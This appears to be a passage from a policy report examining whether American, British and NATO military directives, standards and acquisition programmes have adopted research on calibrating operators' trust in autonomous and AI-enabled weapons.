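Four in ten is a large share, but some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. KJZZ's account doesn't give the officials' answers for each tenet, so the four may have fallen short on something other than trust. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. Programme managers can therefore treat them as good advice rather than requirements.

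The office that teaches staff about the tenets received permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. Officials told the GAO that better access to people with this expertise would help them. A project team would have had few people to ask how to measure soldiers' trust.

### Reports, instructions and standards

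The Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* reports draw more directly on research. The office of Mica Endsley, then the service's chief scientist, published the first volume in 2015. It uses human-factors research on trust and situation awareness to discuss how airmen and autonomous systems should work together. Her successor, Greg Zacharias, wrote the second volume, published in 2019, which treats trust, proficiency and flexibility as among the main conditions for useful autonomy. Both volumes are advice from scientists who knew the literature, and programme managers are not required to follow it.

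By contrast, the Pentagon's 2022 Instruction 5000.95 on human systems integration is binding. It requires programmes to plan for the people who will operate and maintain a system, and divides this work into domains such as human factors engineering, manpower, training and safety. Neither trust nor teaming is a domain. Programmes can apply findings about displays under human factors engineering and findings about calibration under training, but managers can comply with the instruction without knowing about calibrated trust.

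MIL-STD-1472, the military standard on human engineering, sets numerical limits for things like the size of letters on a display and the force needed to work a control. When a contract cites the standard, an inspector can check compliance with a ruler or a force gauge. These limits rest on decades of measuring human eyes and hands, which vary within known ranges and don't depend much on the machine. The right amount of trust depends on the machine, so one number could not apply to every system, but a standard could still specify how to measure reliance and leave each programme to set its own pass mark.

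Testers have gone furthest in putting the research to practical use. In December 2024 the Pentagon's operational test office issued Manual 5000.101 on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which supports that office, had already developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test and published an initial validation of it in 2020. Operators rate nine statements, some about whether they understand the system and others about how well it performs. Mezzacappa and colleagues list it with the Jian scale among the questionnaires available to testers. The test sets no required score, so a tester can report an average of five out of seven without having any rule for whether five is too low or too high.

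### The centre for calibrated trust

The Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023 with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Its task was to find better ways of assuring that AI systems are trustworthy before troops receive them, with particular attention to how people interact with them. The Army's Armaments Center in New Jersey handled the work on weapons, including the survey of 114 soldiers at six events. Few American documents or institutions use the laboratories' idea of calibration so openly.

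Mezzacappa and colleagues built the survey with help from soldiers, whereas the Buffalo group had started from civilians' ideas about the word "trust". Through a West Point cadet working as an intern, they found a major and a sergeant first class with wide experience, who advised on the questions. The form combined ratings from 1 to 5, true-or-false questions and short written answers, so that soldiers could explain their preferences.

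The factor analysis drew on at most 67 soldiers. The three dimensions that the researchers could interpret were whether the weapon would follow the mission plan and function properly, whether it was negligent or dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The contrast between functioning and danger resembles the split between trust and distrust that analysts found in the Jian scale, but the sample is too small to establish it.

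For the project's other method, researchers lived alongside soldiers for a month, from before their training on new equipment until after mock battles. They attached audio recorders to commanders' and operators' packs and clipped cameras to uniforms. In those exercises, 11 members of one platoon filled in questionnaires before and after training, after platoon missions and after company missions. Repeating the questionnaire could show when trust changed, which a single form at the end can't. Recordings may also reveal behaviour that soldiers don't mention, such as sending someone to check a drone's report.

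It is unclear whether the centre was still operating in late 2026. In 2025 the team expected future funding to pay for a full analysis of its data. There is no public sign that the survey has become a standard test or that a programme has used its scores to accept or reject a weapon. The developers themselves had doubts about the survey, so a test office would have been unwise to adopt that version.

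### Targeting doctrine

Doctrine has moved faster than measurement. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint doctrine on targeting, which covers how American forces decide what to strike. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reporters reviewed it for *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes humans as initiating actions in current practice and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

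This would move targeting from about level 3 to level 4 or 5 on the British PACT scale, so that the machine acts unless somebody stops it, as Patriot did in automatic mode. The chapter is about the future, however. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

The doctrine also warns forces not to depend too heavily on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of the same *Bloomberg* report. The warning does not explain how a commander can detect over-reliance.

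A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision drew on exercises, wargames and an assessment of the future security environment, among other sources. The spokesperson did not mention laboratory research, though it may have been one of the other sources.

### How far each document goes

The table below classifies each document by its strongest link to the research. Rules about interfaces or testing that don't mention trust appear as related wording.

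| Document | Date | Relevant content | Laboratory research cited | Uptake | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | 2012, amended 2017 | Interface that trained operators can readily understand | None in the interface clause | Related wording | Department of Defense |
| *Autonomous Horizons* | 2015 and 2019 | Advice on trust and teaming | Yes | Cited results | |
| MIL-STD-1472 | Current edition 2020 | Numerical limits for displays and controls | Not known | Thresholds, but none for trust | |
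| Instruction 5000.95 | 2022 | Planning for operators and maintainers | Not known | Related wording | |
| Responsible AI implementation plan | 2022 | "Ensure warfighter trust" | Not known | Mention | Mezzacappa and colleagues |
| Directive 3000.09 | 2023 | Transparent feedback; training on the limits of autonomy | No | Related wording | Department of Defense |
| Test manual 5000.101 | 2024 | Operational tests of AI-enabled systems | Not known | Test procedure, not specific to trust | |
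| Survey of 114 soldiers | 2025 | Questionnaire on trust in armed AI | Yes | Experimental test method | Mezzacappa and colleagues |
| Joint targeting doctrine | April 2026 | Warning against over-reliance | Not known | Mention | Bloomberg; Mail.ru |
| NSPM-11 | June 2026 | Reliable and controllable AI | Not known | Related wording | Edwards |

No document in the table sets a threshold for trust or reliance.

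### Why research budgets seldom mention trust

The uptake may have been thin partly because the Pentagon was paying for little research on trust. CSET, the Georgetown University centre, examined descriptions of the military's science and technology programmes and found the word "trust" in 18 of 789 research components related to autonomy (2.3%) and 11 of 287 related to AI (3.8%). The counts came from the 2020 budget and covered the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and DARPA, according to Defense One's *Will Commanders Trust Their New AI Weapons and Tools?* (October 2020).

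CSET offers two explanations. Technology had moved faster than research, so there were many studies of trust in autopilots and industrial robots but fewer of trust in software that learns. Trust is also hard to define and measure, so developers tried to "build trust into the system" by making machines more transparent, explainable and reliable. For example, engineers working on driverless supply trucks might let soldiers ask what a truck would do if it met an obstacle.

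The centre thinks this engineering approach is necessary but not enough. Trust built into a system for one team may not carry over to new members or another kind of mission, and stress, unit culture and nationality also affect how people respond to machines. The F-16 units that at first flew with Auto-GCAS switched off support the point about unit culture.

Counting one word is a crude way to measure research, however, because it leaves out work on trust that uses other terms. The Army's combat vehicle research in the same budget included joint decision-making by people and intelligent agents, which is teaming research whether or not "trust" appears in the description. The count also doesn't reflect the size of each component, so a single line could represent a whole portfolio of grants like the Air Force's Trust and Influence programme. It can also overstate the amount of research, because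 some of AFRL's directorates used "trust" in unrelated senses.

The explanation that technology outpaced research is plausible but incomplete. By 2020, the Army had been publishing experiments on people working with advisory agents for six years. Those agents followed scripts, so the experiments couldn't show how people respond to a machine whose behaviour changes as it learns.

Neither CSET nor Defense One includes a response from the Pentagon. The National Academies' 57 research goals, published in 2022, support CSET's finding that much was missing. The counts also predate the calibrated-trust centre and the responsible AI plan. Repeating them on a recent budget would take little work and would show whether these initiatives brought more research or only more policy.

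### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

ARL had studied the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle in its simulator and at Fort Carson, so the vehicle's program should have been the most likely place for the laboratory's research on teaming to be used and for its findings on trust to become requirements.

The Army ended the programme in 2025, before production, while cutting back its other vehicle plans. Public argument centred on cost and on how easily a cheap drone could destroy an expensive robot. Soldiers at Fort Carson had rated the robot as untrustworthy five years earlier, but no public evidence connects their ratings with the cancellation. The cancellation closed the research's route into the field, so the programme can't show whether the research would have influenced a vehicle in service.

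The Army still wants robotic vehicles. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, acting Army secretary Adam Telle issued guidance on 1 October 2026 that called for faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and of teams of crewed and uncrewed systems by fiscal year 2028, which ends that September. The guidance also puts acquisition of autonomous systems under a single executive and creates autonomous units in several branches. The article's summary of the guidance mentions no requirement for what crews must understand about their robots.

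Two years is short compared with the research. AFRL needed three years to study how F-16 pilots came to trust one system that was already flying. The Army could save time by testing the next vehicle against the failures it saw at Fort Carson.

### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are semi-autonomous uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. According to Executive Gov, the service awarded production contracts to Anduril and General Atomics in June 2026 and plans to have 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and eventually 1,000. Airforce Technology reports that the service requested $996.5 million to buy aircraft in fiscal year 2027 and another $150 million towards purchases in 2028.

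Trust was a prominent subject in public discussion of the aircraft. In July 2026 Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, told a roundtable that operators "have to accumulate a basis for trust over time". Military Times reports that he thought simulations with a person in the cockpit were the best way to do this, because pilots can complete many more trials than in flight. He expected the aircraft to join Red Flag, a large air combat exercise in Nevada, and worried that the Air Force might use early setbacks as an excuse to back away.

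His worry has some basis in the history of Auto-GCAS, whose early errors harmed trust until pilots learned what had caused them. Kendall also said that in simulations, pilots with the uncrewed jets were soundly beating those without them and losing no crewed fighters. This is a good reason to want the aircraft, but it doesn't show whether pilots would notice when one was about to do something wrong, especially if the simulated autonomy always worked as designed.

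In October an F-22 pilot directed one of Anduril's aircraft, the YFQ-44A, in flight. The pilot sent broad tactical instructions, and the aircraft's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. This form of delegation resembles play-calling. The Air Force did not disclose the specific manoeuvres or tasks, or details of the software, according to Airforce Technology.

Executive Gov's list of participants includes a test wing, an evaluation squadron, a software group, an experimental operations unit and two programme offices, but not AFRL's trust researchers. Neither account mentions a measure of the pilot's trust, workload or interventions, though the Air Force may have collected such data without announcing it. The flight also couldn't test for a pull-down effect among several drones, because one pilot directed one aircraft.

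The Air Force had signed the production contracts four months before the October flight, so data from the flight will go into software and tactics, not into the decision to buy. Pilots get most of the information they need about an uncrewed partner through software, which is easier to change than an airframe. If the data show that pilots can't tell why the aircraft has broken off an attack, the Air Force could still improve the display.

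The Air Force has published targets for aircraft numbers and funding, but no threshold for how much of an aircraft's behaviour a pilot must be able to predict or how quickly she must notice an error. Such requirements may exist in classified documents, and the Air Force would have good reason to hide the point at which a pilot loses track of her drones.

### What a requirement on reliance would involve

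Such a requirement would be harder to write than one about letter size, but it would be possible. Suppose that an office required pilots to stop at least 90% of an aircraft's wrong actions in time. To claim this with 95% confidence, testers would need a test that a worse group of pilots had less than a 5% chance of passing. Pilots who stop exactly 90% of wrong actions have a probability of 0.9ⁿ of stopping n in a row, which first falls below 5% when n is 29 (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The testers would therefore have to present 29 wrong actions, and the pilots would have to stop all of them. If the test allowed one miss, it would need 46.

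A reliable aircraft would take far too long to make 29 mistakes by itself, so testers would have to insert errors. They would also need to limit how many correct actions the pilots could block, because otherwise a pilot who blocked everything would pass.

The calculation treats each error as an independent trial. When ten pilots each face three errors, the trials aren't quite independent, since one inattentive pilot could miss all three, and a real test would need more pilots or more errors. Pilots who know the test contains deliberate errors will also be more alert than on an ordinary mission.

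On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a four-star command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. Its model for buying autonomous systems relies on a different kind of evidence. In a letter of 19 October, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, write that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and promise that competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide which systems expand and which end.

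Competitions with real troops could help the laboratories' cause in one respect, because they should expose disuse. A robot that soldiers refuse to use will score badly. An interface that confuses its crew should also do poorly. Under the older process, Patriot's testers could report that crews were struggling, and nobody was required to act.

A competition is much less likely to expose misuse. If a system is wrong once in 100 engagements on average and its crew approves everything, a trial of 50 engagements has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing no errors. That crew would usually get a perfect score, and would finish sooner than a crew that checked each target. Combat would eventually reveal the problem, as it did with Patriot in 2003.

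## Adoption in British and NATO doctrine and acquisition

Britain's binding policy on military AI recommends, but does not require, calibrating users' trust, and it sets no threshold. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not mention calibrating trust. Other British and NATO texts mention trust or set rules on related subjects, but only a concept note from 2018 cites experiments with operators.

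### The concept note of 2018

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) is a joint concept note. Unlike doctrine, a concept note looks ahead, in this case to 2035, and guides the people who write policy and plan equipment. Project teams are not required to follow it.

The note cites Hawley's 2017 account of Patriot to argue that automated weapons need well-integrated operators to guard against catastrophic errors. It attributes the same lesson to Dstl's work on variable autonomy, in which a machine's authority can change during a task. But the footnote lists only Hawley's report, so an outsider can't check what Dstl found.

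The note also describes trials that Dstl and QinetiQ ran in 2016 of how well operators handle four or five systems at once. Operators could manage as long as no system needed concentrated attention. They could keep watching four video feeds, but flying one drone through difficult terrain took all their attention, and they ignored the others, intentionally or not. An acquisition office could use this to limit the number of drones per operator, but the note doesn't give the number of participants or their error rates. It uses the result only to argue that operators should be able to vary how closely they control each machine.

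The same passage cites a 2004 study for the claim that one person can control 80 or more drones if the swarm looks like a single entity. The claim does not cover whether that person could spot a faulty drone in the swarm.

The document lists four influences on trust: understanding how a system works, its predictability, its familiarity and the context. Only context, which the document illustrates with drivers who slow down on icy roads, clearly describes calibrated trust. Familiarity can also raise trust in a machine just because it hasn't failed yet.

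The note is more useful on the number of machines per operator. When that number is higher, a drop in reliability quickly lowers trust in the whole system, and low trust adds to the workload. For example, an operator who supervises ten drones and gives each a one-minute check every half hour spends 20 minutes of every hour checking. If poor reliability leads her to check twice as often, she spends 40 minutes.

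The ministry returned to the subject with *Decision-making* (Walker and Smeddle, 2024), which examines how teams of people and machines make decisions. The ministry released it unedited, ahead of a concept note on command and control, so the paper is non-binding discussion material.

### The Army's draft

The British Army took a clearer position in its January 2022 draft *Approach to Robotics and Autonomous Systems*. The draft says trust should be "optimised rather than simply maximised" and warns in plain language of both misuse and disuse, but it cites no study for this.

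The document thanks Dstl, among other bodies, for comments. It cites Dstl publications for its definitions of autonomy and machine learning, but not for anything about trust. A Dstl psychologist may have suggested the sentence about optimising trust, or Dstl may only have corrected the definitions.

Other parts of the draft assume trust should simply grow. A diagram shows it rising with technology as soldiers first control machines, then give them tasks, and finally supervise them. The Army planned to equip a light brigade combat team with robotic systems by 2025 and to spread them through a division by 2035. The plan included trustworthy interfaces and digital training, but the Army intended to judge progress by operational advantage, and the draft has no measure of whether soldiers rely on the machines at the right times.

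### Was trust "underdeveloped"?

Two months before the Army's draft, *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021), a review for King's College London's Policy Institute, had concluded that trust in autonomous systems among the armed forces was "underdeveloped". The evidence for this was thin. The review relied entirely on existing documents, mostly reports from outside academic journals. In the only military survey it covered, Australian officer cadets rated 13 considerations in using autonomous systems. Concerns about safety and accurate targeting lowered their trust, while reduced operating costs mattered little.

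Krause acknowledges that the subject is badly under-researched, so the finding that trust is underdeveloped is a judgement about armed forces in general, not a measurement of British personnel. It also implies that trust should increase, although Krause warns elsewhere against over-trust.

Krause's review also overstates the 2018 concept note by presenting its four influences on trust as areas in which the ministry has said it will develop trust. The note only lists them as influences.

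### The AI policy and its directive

In June 2022 the ministry published an AI strategy and a policy called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The policy sets five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a government unit, developed the principles with the ministry, according to its *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). Their documented origin is therefore ethics policy, as with the Pentagon's wording on explainable weapons. The principle of understanding requires "relevant individuals", a phrase as vague as the Pentagon's "relevant personnel", to understand a system and its outputs appropriately.

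The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, turns the principles into instructions. It is a Joint Service Publication, a type of document that sets rules or guidance for the whole ministry and the armed forces. The ministry had issued it internally by May, according to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), and published the first part in November.

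The directive covers many more of the systems the laboratories study than the Pentagon's weapons directive does. It applies to software that recognises objects in surveillance images, recommends courses of action or plans logistics. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones.

| Subject | Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Identify everyone who will interact with the AI and work out how much they need to understand | Fit explanations to each group; design interfaces that let users understand the system's behaviour |
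| Design and testing | Write human-factors requirements with acceptance criteria; involve users in testing, including after the AI is retrained | Apply findings from the human sciences |
| Division of work | Analyse which functions people and AI perform in every mode | Where AI advises an operator, identify other sources of information |
| Training | Train and supervise staff until they are competent | Consider users' need to calibrate their trust under different conditions |

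The acceptance criteria come closest to a requirement with a threshold, but each team writes its own. A team buying software that labels vehicles in drone footage could require operators to catch 90% of wrong labels within ten seconds, or require 80% of users to find the screen easy to read. Either criterion would seem to satisfy the directive.

Retesting with users after retraining is consistent with the research, because an update can undo calibrated trust. If retraining makes an image classifier better under trees and worse over desert, an analyst who learned its old weaknesses will check the wrong images.

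The directive recommends calibrating trust but does not require it, so a team can leave trust out of its training analysis without breaking a compulsory rule. It describes training as critical for calibrating trust and calls for unusual scenarios that put people and machines under stress, much as Hawley's team wanted for Patriot crews.

The directive makes particular people responsible for following it. Each major organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must submit a yearly statement of ethical assurance with supporting evidence. All had appointed an officer by 2025, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. This is an improvement on the Patriot test, after which nobody had to act on the crews' difficulties. However, the officer may never hear about over-reliance unless a project records it as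 a risk.

Teams also have some leeway in complying with the directive. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will do so.

### Tracing research in the directive

JSP 936's reference list contains no Dstl study of operators' trust. It does include the 2018 concept note, through which findings from Patriot and the 2016 trials may have reached the directive. The directive also takes its criteria for good training data (relevant, complete, balanced and accurate) from a 2021 paper whose lead author, Rob Ashmore, worked at Dstl. This is a documented use of Dstl expertise in software assurance rather than psychology.

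Similar wording in the directive can be especially misleading. Its foreword refers to the risks of AI's "use, misuse or disuse", a phrase close to the title of the 1997 article in which Parasuraman and Riley defined those terms. But according to a note, AI helped to produce the foreword, so the phrase may have come from a language model rather than an official who knew the article.

### The human factors standard

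For military equipment, JSP 936 requires teams to follow the human factors process in JSP 912. The associated Defence Standard 00-251 covers human factors integration in defence systems. JSP 936 acknowledges in a footnote that neither document specifically addresses AI. A supplier could therefore follow the standard without considering how operators will treat software that is sometimes wrong for no visible reason, unless the project team adds this requirement to the contract.

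The standard requires teams to consider the people who will use a system, as does the Pentagon's instruction on human systems integration. JSP 936 cites the 2021 version of the standard, published four years after the fuller account of the RoboLeader experiments. The ministry's footnote is good evidence that the research on agents that explain their reasoning had not shaped the standard.

### Dstl's advisory role

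Dstl advises the ministry but does not write its rules. JSP 936 makes the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit responsible for policy, and the Defence AI Centre responsible for technical guidance and for coordinating training requirements for AI roles. Dstl can offer the centre scientific advice, but the directive names no role for Dstl and does not oblige the centre to follow its advice. The directive also binds Dstl as a research provider, because its rules apply from the earliest stage of research.

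Dstl collaborated on a set of discussion cards about the ethical principles, a public example of its work with project teams. One card covers *JSP 936*, and another includes the question "How much trust is enough?" That is the right question for calibration, but the cards are meant to start a discussion, and teams don't have to measure anything afterwards.

The second part of *JSP 936*, a more detailed toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is restricted. According to the card on it, the public can't obtain the toolkit and readers should ask their contact at the ministry or Dstl. Dstl's staff therefore seem to help give project teams access. Outsiders can't tell whether the toolkit contains a method for measuring reliance.

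### NATO's principles and standards

NATO adopted an AI strategy in October 2021 and revised it in July 2024. Its six principles of responsible use are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes appropriate interaction between people and machines and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Allies carry out these political commitments through their own rules. The principles don't specify how well an operator must understand a system or how a nation should test the system.

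Standardisation agreements are more specific. Allies ratify them, sometimes with reservations, and then implement them in their own forces. STANAG 4586 sets common interfaces so that one ally's control station can work with another's drone, at levels ranging from receiving its data to controlling the whole flight. It does not set a required level of operator trust or understanding. An operator might take over an ally's drone that fails in ways her own never does, so her experience would be a poor guide to how far to trust it.

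NATO does not appear to have a comparable agreement on human control of AI. In 2024 its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, and the UK Ministry of Defence expected the board's work to inform later versions of JSP 936. If the standard included a test of users' reliance on AI, it could bring the research into British rules without a separate British effort.

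### Why a panel report binds no one

A finding from the Human Factors and Medicine panel becomes a NATO standard only after a nation or committee proposes an agreement, specialists draft it, and allies accept it. Allies don't ratify the panel's reports. A nation can also put a finding directly into its own rules.

None of the British texts credits one of the panel's reports on teaming or human control, and there is no documented case of such a report shaping a NATO standard. The closest link is in JSP 936, which quotes a definition of autonomy from a 2020 report by NATO's Science and Technology Organization, the panel's parent body. That report forecast technology trends, and the directive gives its own description of an autonomous system before the quotation. HFM-330's report on human control came out in January 2026, too late for the directive, although the group's members could have shared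 their ideas with national officials earlier.

JSP 936 also uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", which is almost identical to part of the title of a paper for the panel's HFM-377 symposium. The researchers may have taken the phrase from British policy rather than the other way round.

| Text | Date | Duty concerning operators | Dstl research cited | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
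| *Human-Machine Teaming* | 2018 | None | Yes, the 2016 trials | Cited results |
| Defence Standard 00-251 | 2021 version | Human factors process that does not specifically address AI | Not known | Related wording |
| Army approach | 2022 draft | None | For definitions only | Mention of trust |
| *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* | 2022 | Relevant people must understand the system | Not known | Related wording |
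| JSP 936, part 1 | 2024 | Compulsory user testing and acceptance criteria; calibrating trust only recommended | On training data, not trust | Mention of trust, with no threshold |
| NATO AI strategy | 2021, revised 2024 | Understandable and governable systems | Not known | Related wording |
| STANAG 4586 | Successive editions | None on trust | Not known | None known |

None of these texts records a change to a system's design because of research on trust, though such changes may have taken place. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Service Publication (JSP)* web page, GOV.UK doesn't carry all JSPs, and the public version of JSP 936 replaces references to internal policy with a placeholder. Dstl may also have improved a display or a contract through unpublished advice.

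The absence of a trust threshold in JSP 936 is firmer evidence, because the directive's first part is public. The ministry committed to reviewing the directive at least every two years, so a review of the published version was due by November 2026. Changing "should" to "must" in the paragraph on training analysis would require every project team to consider how users calibrate their trust.
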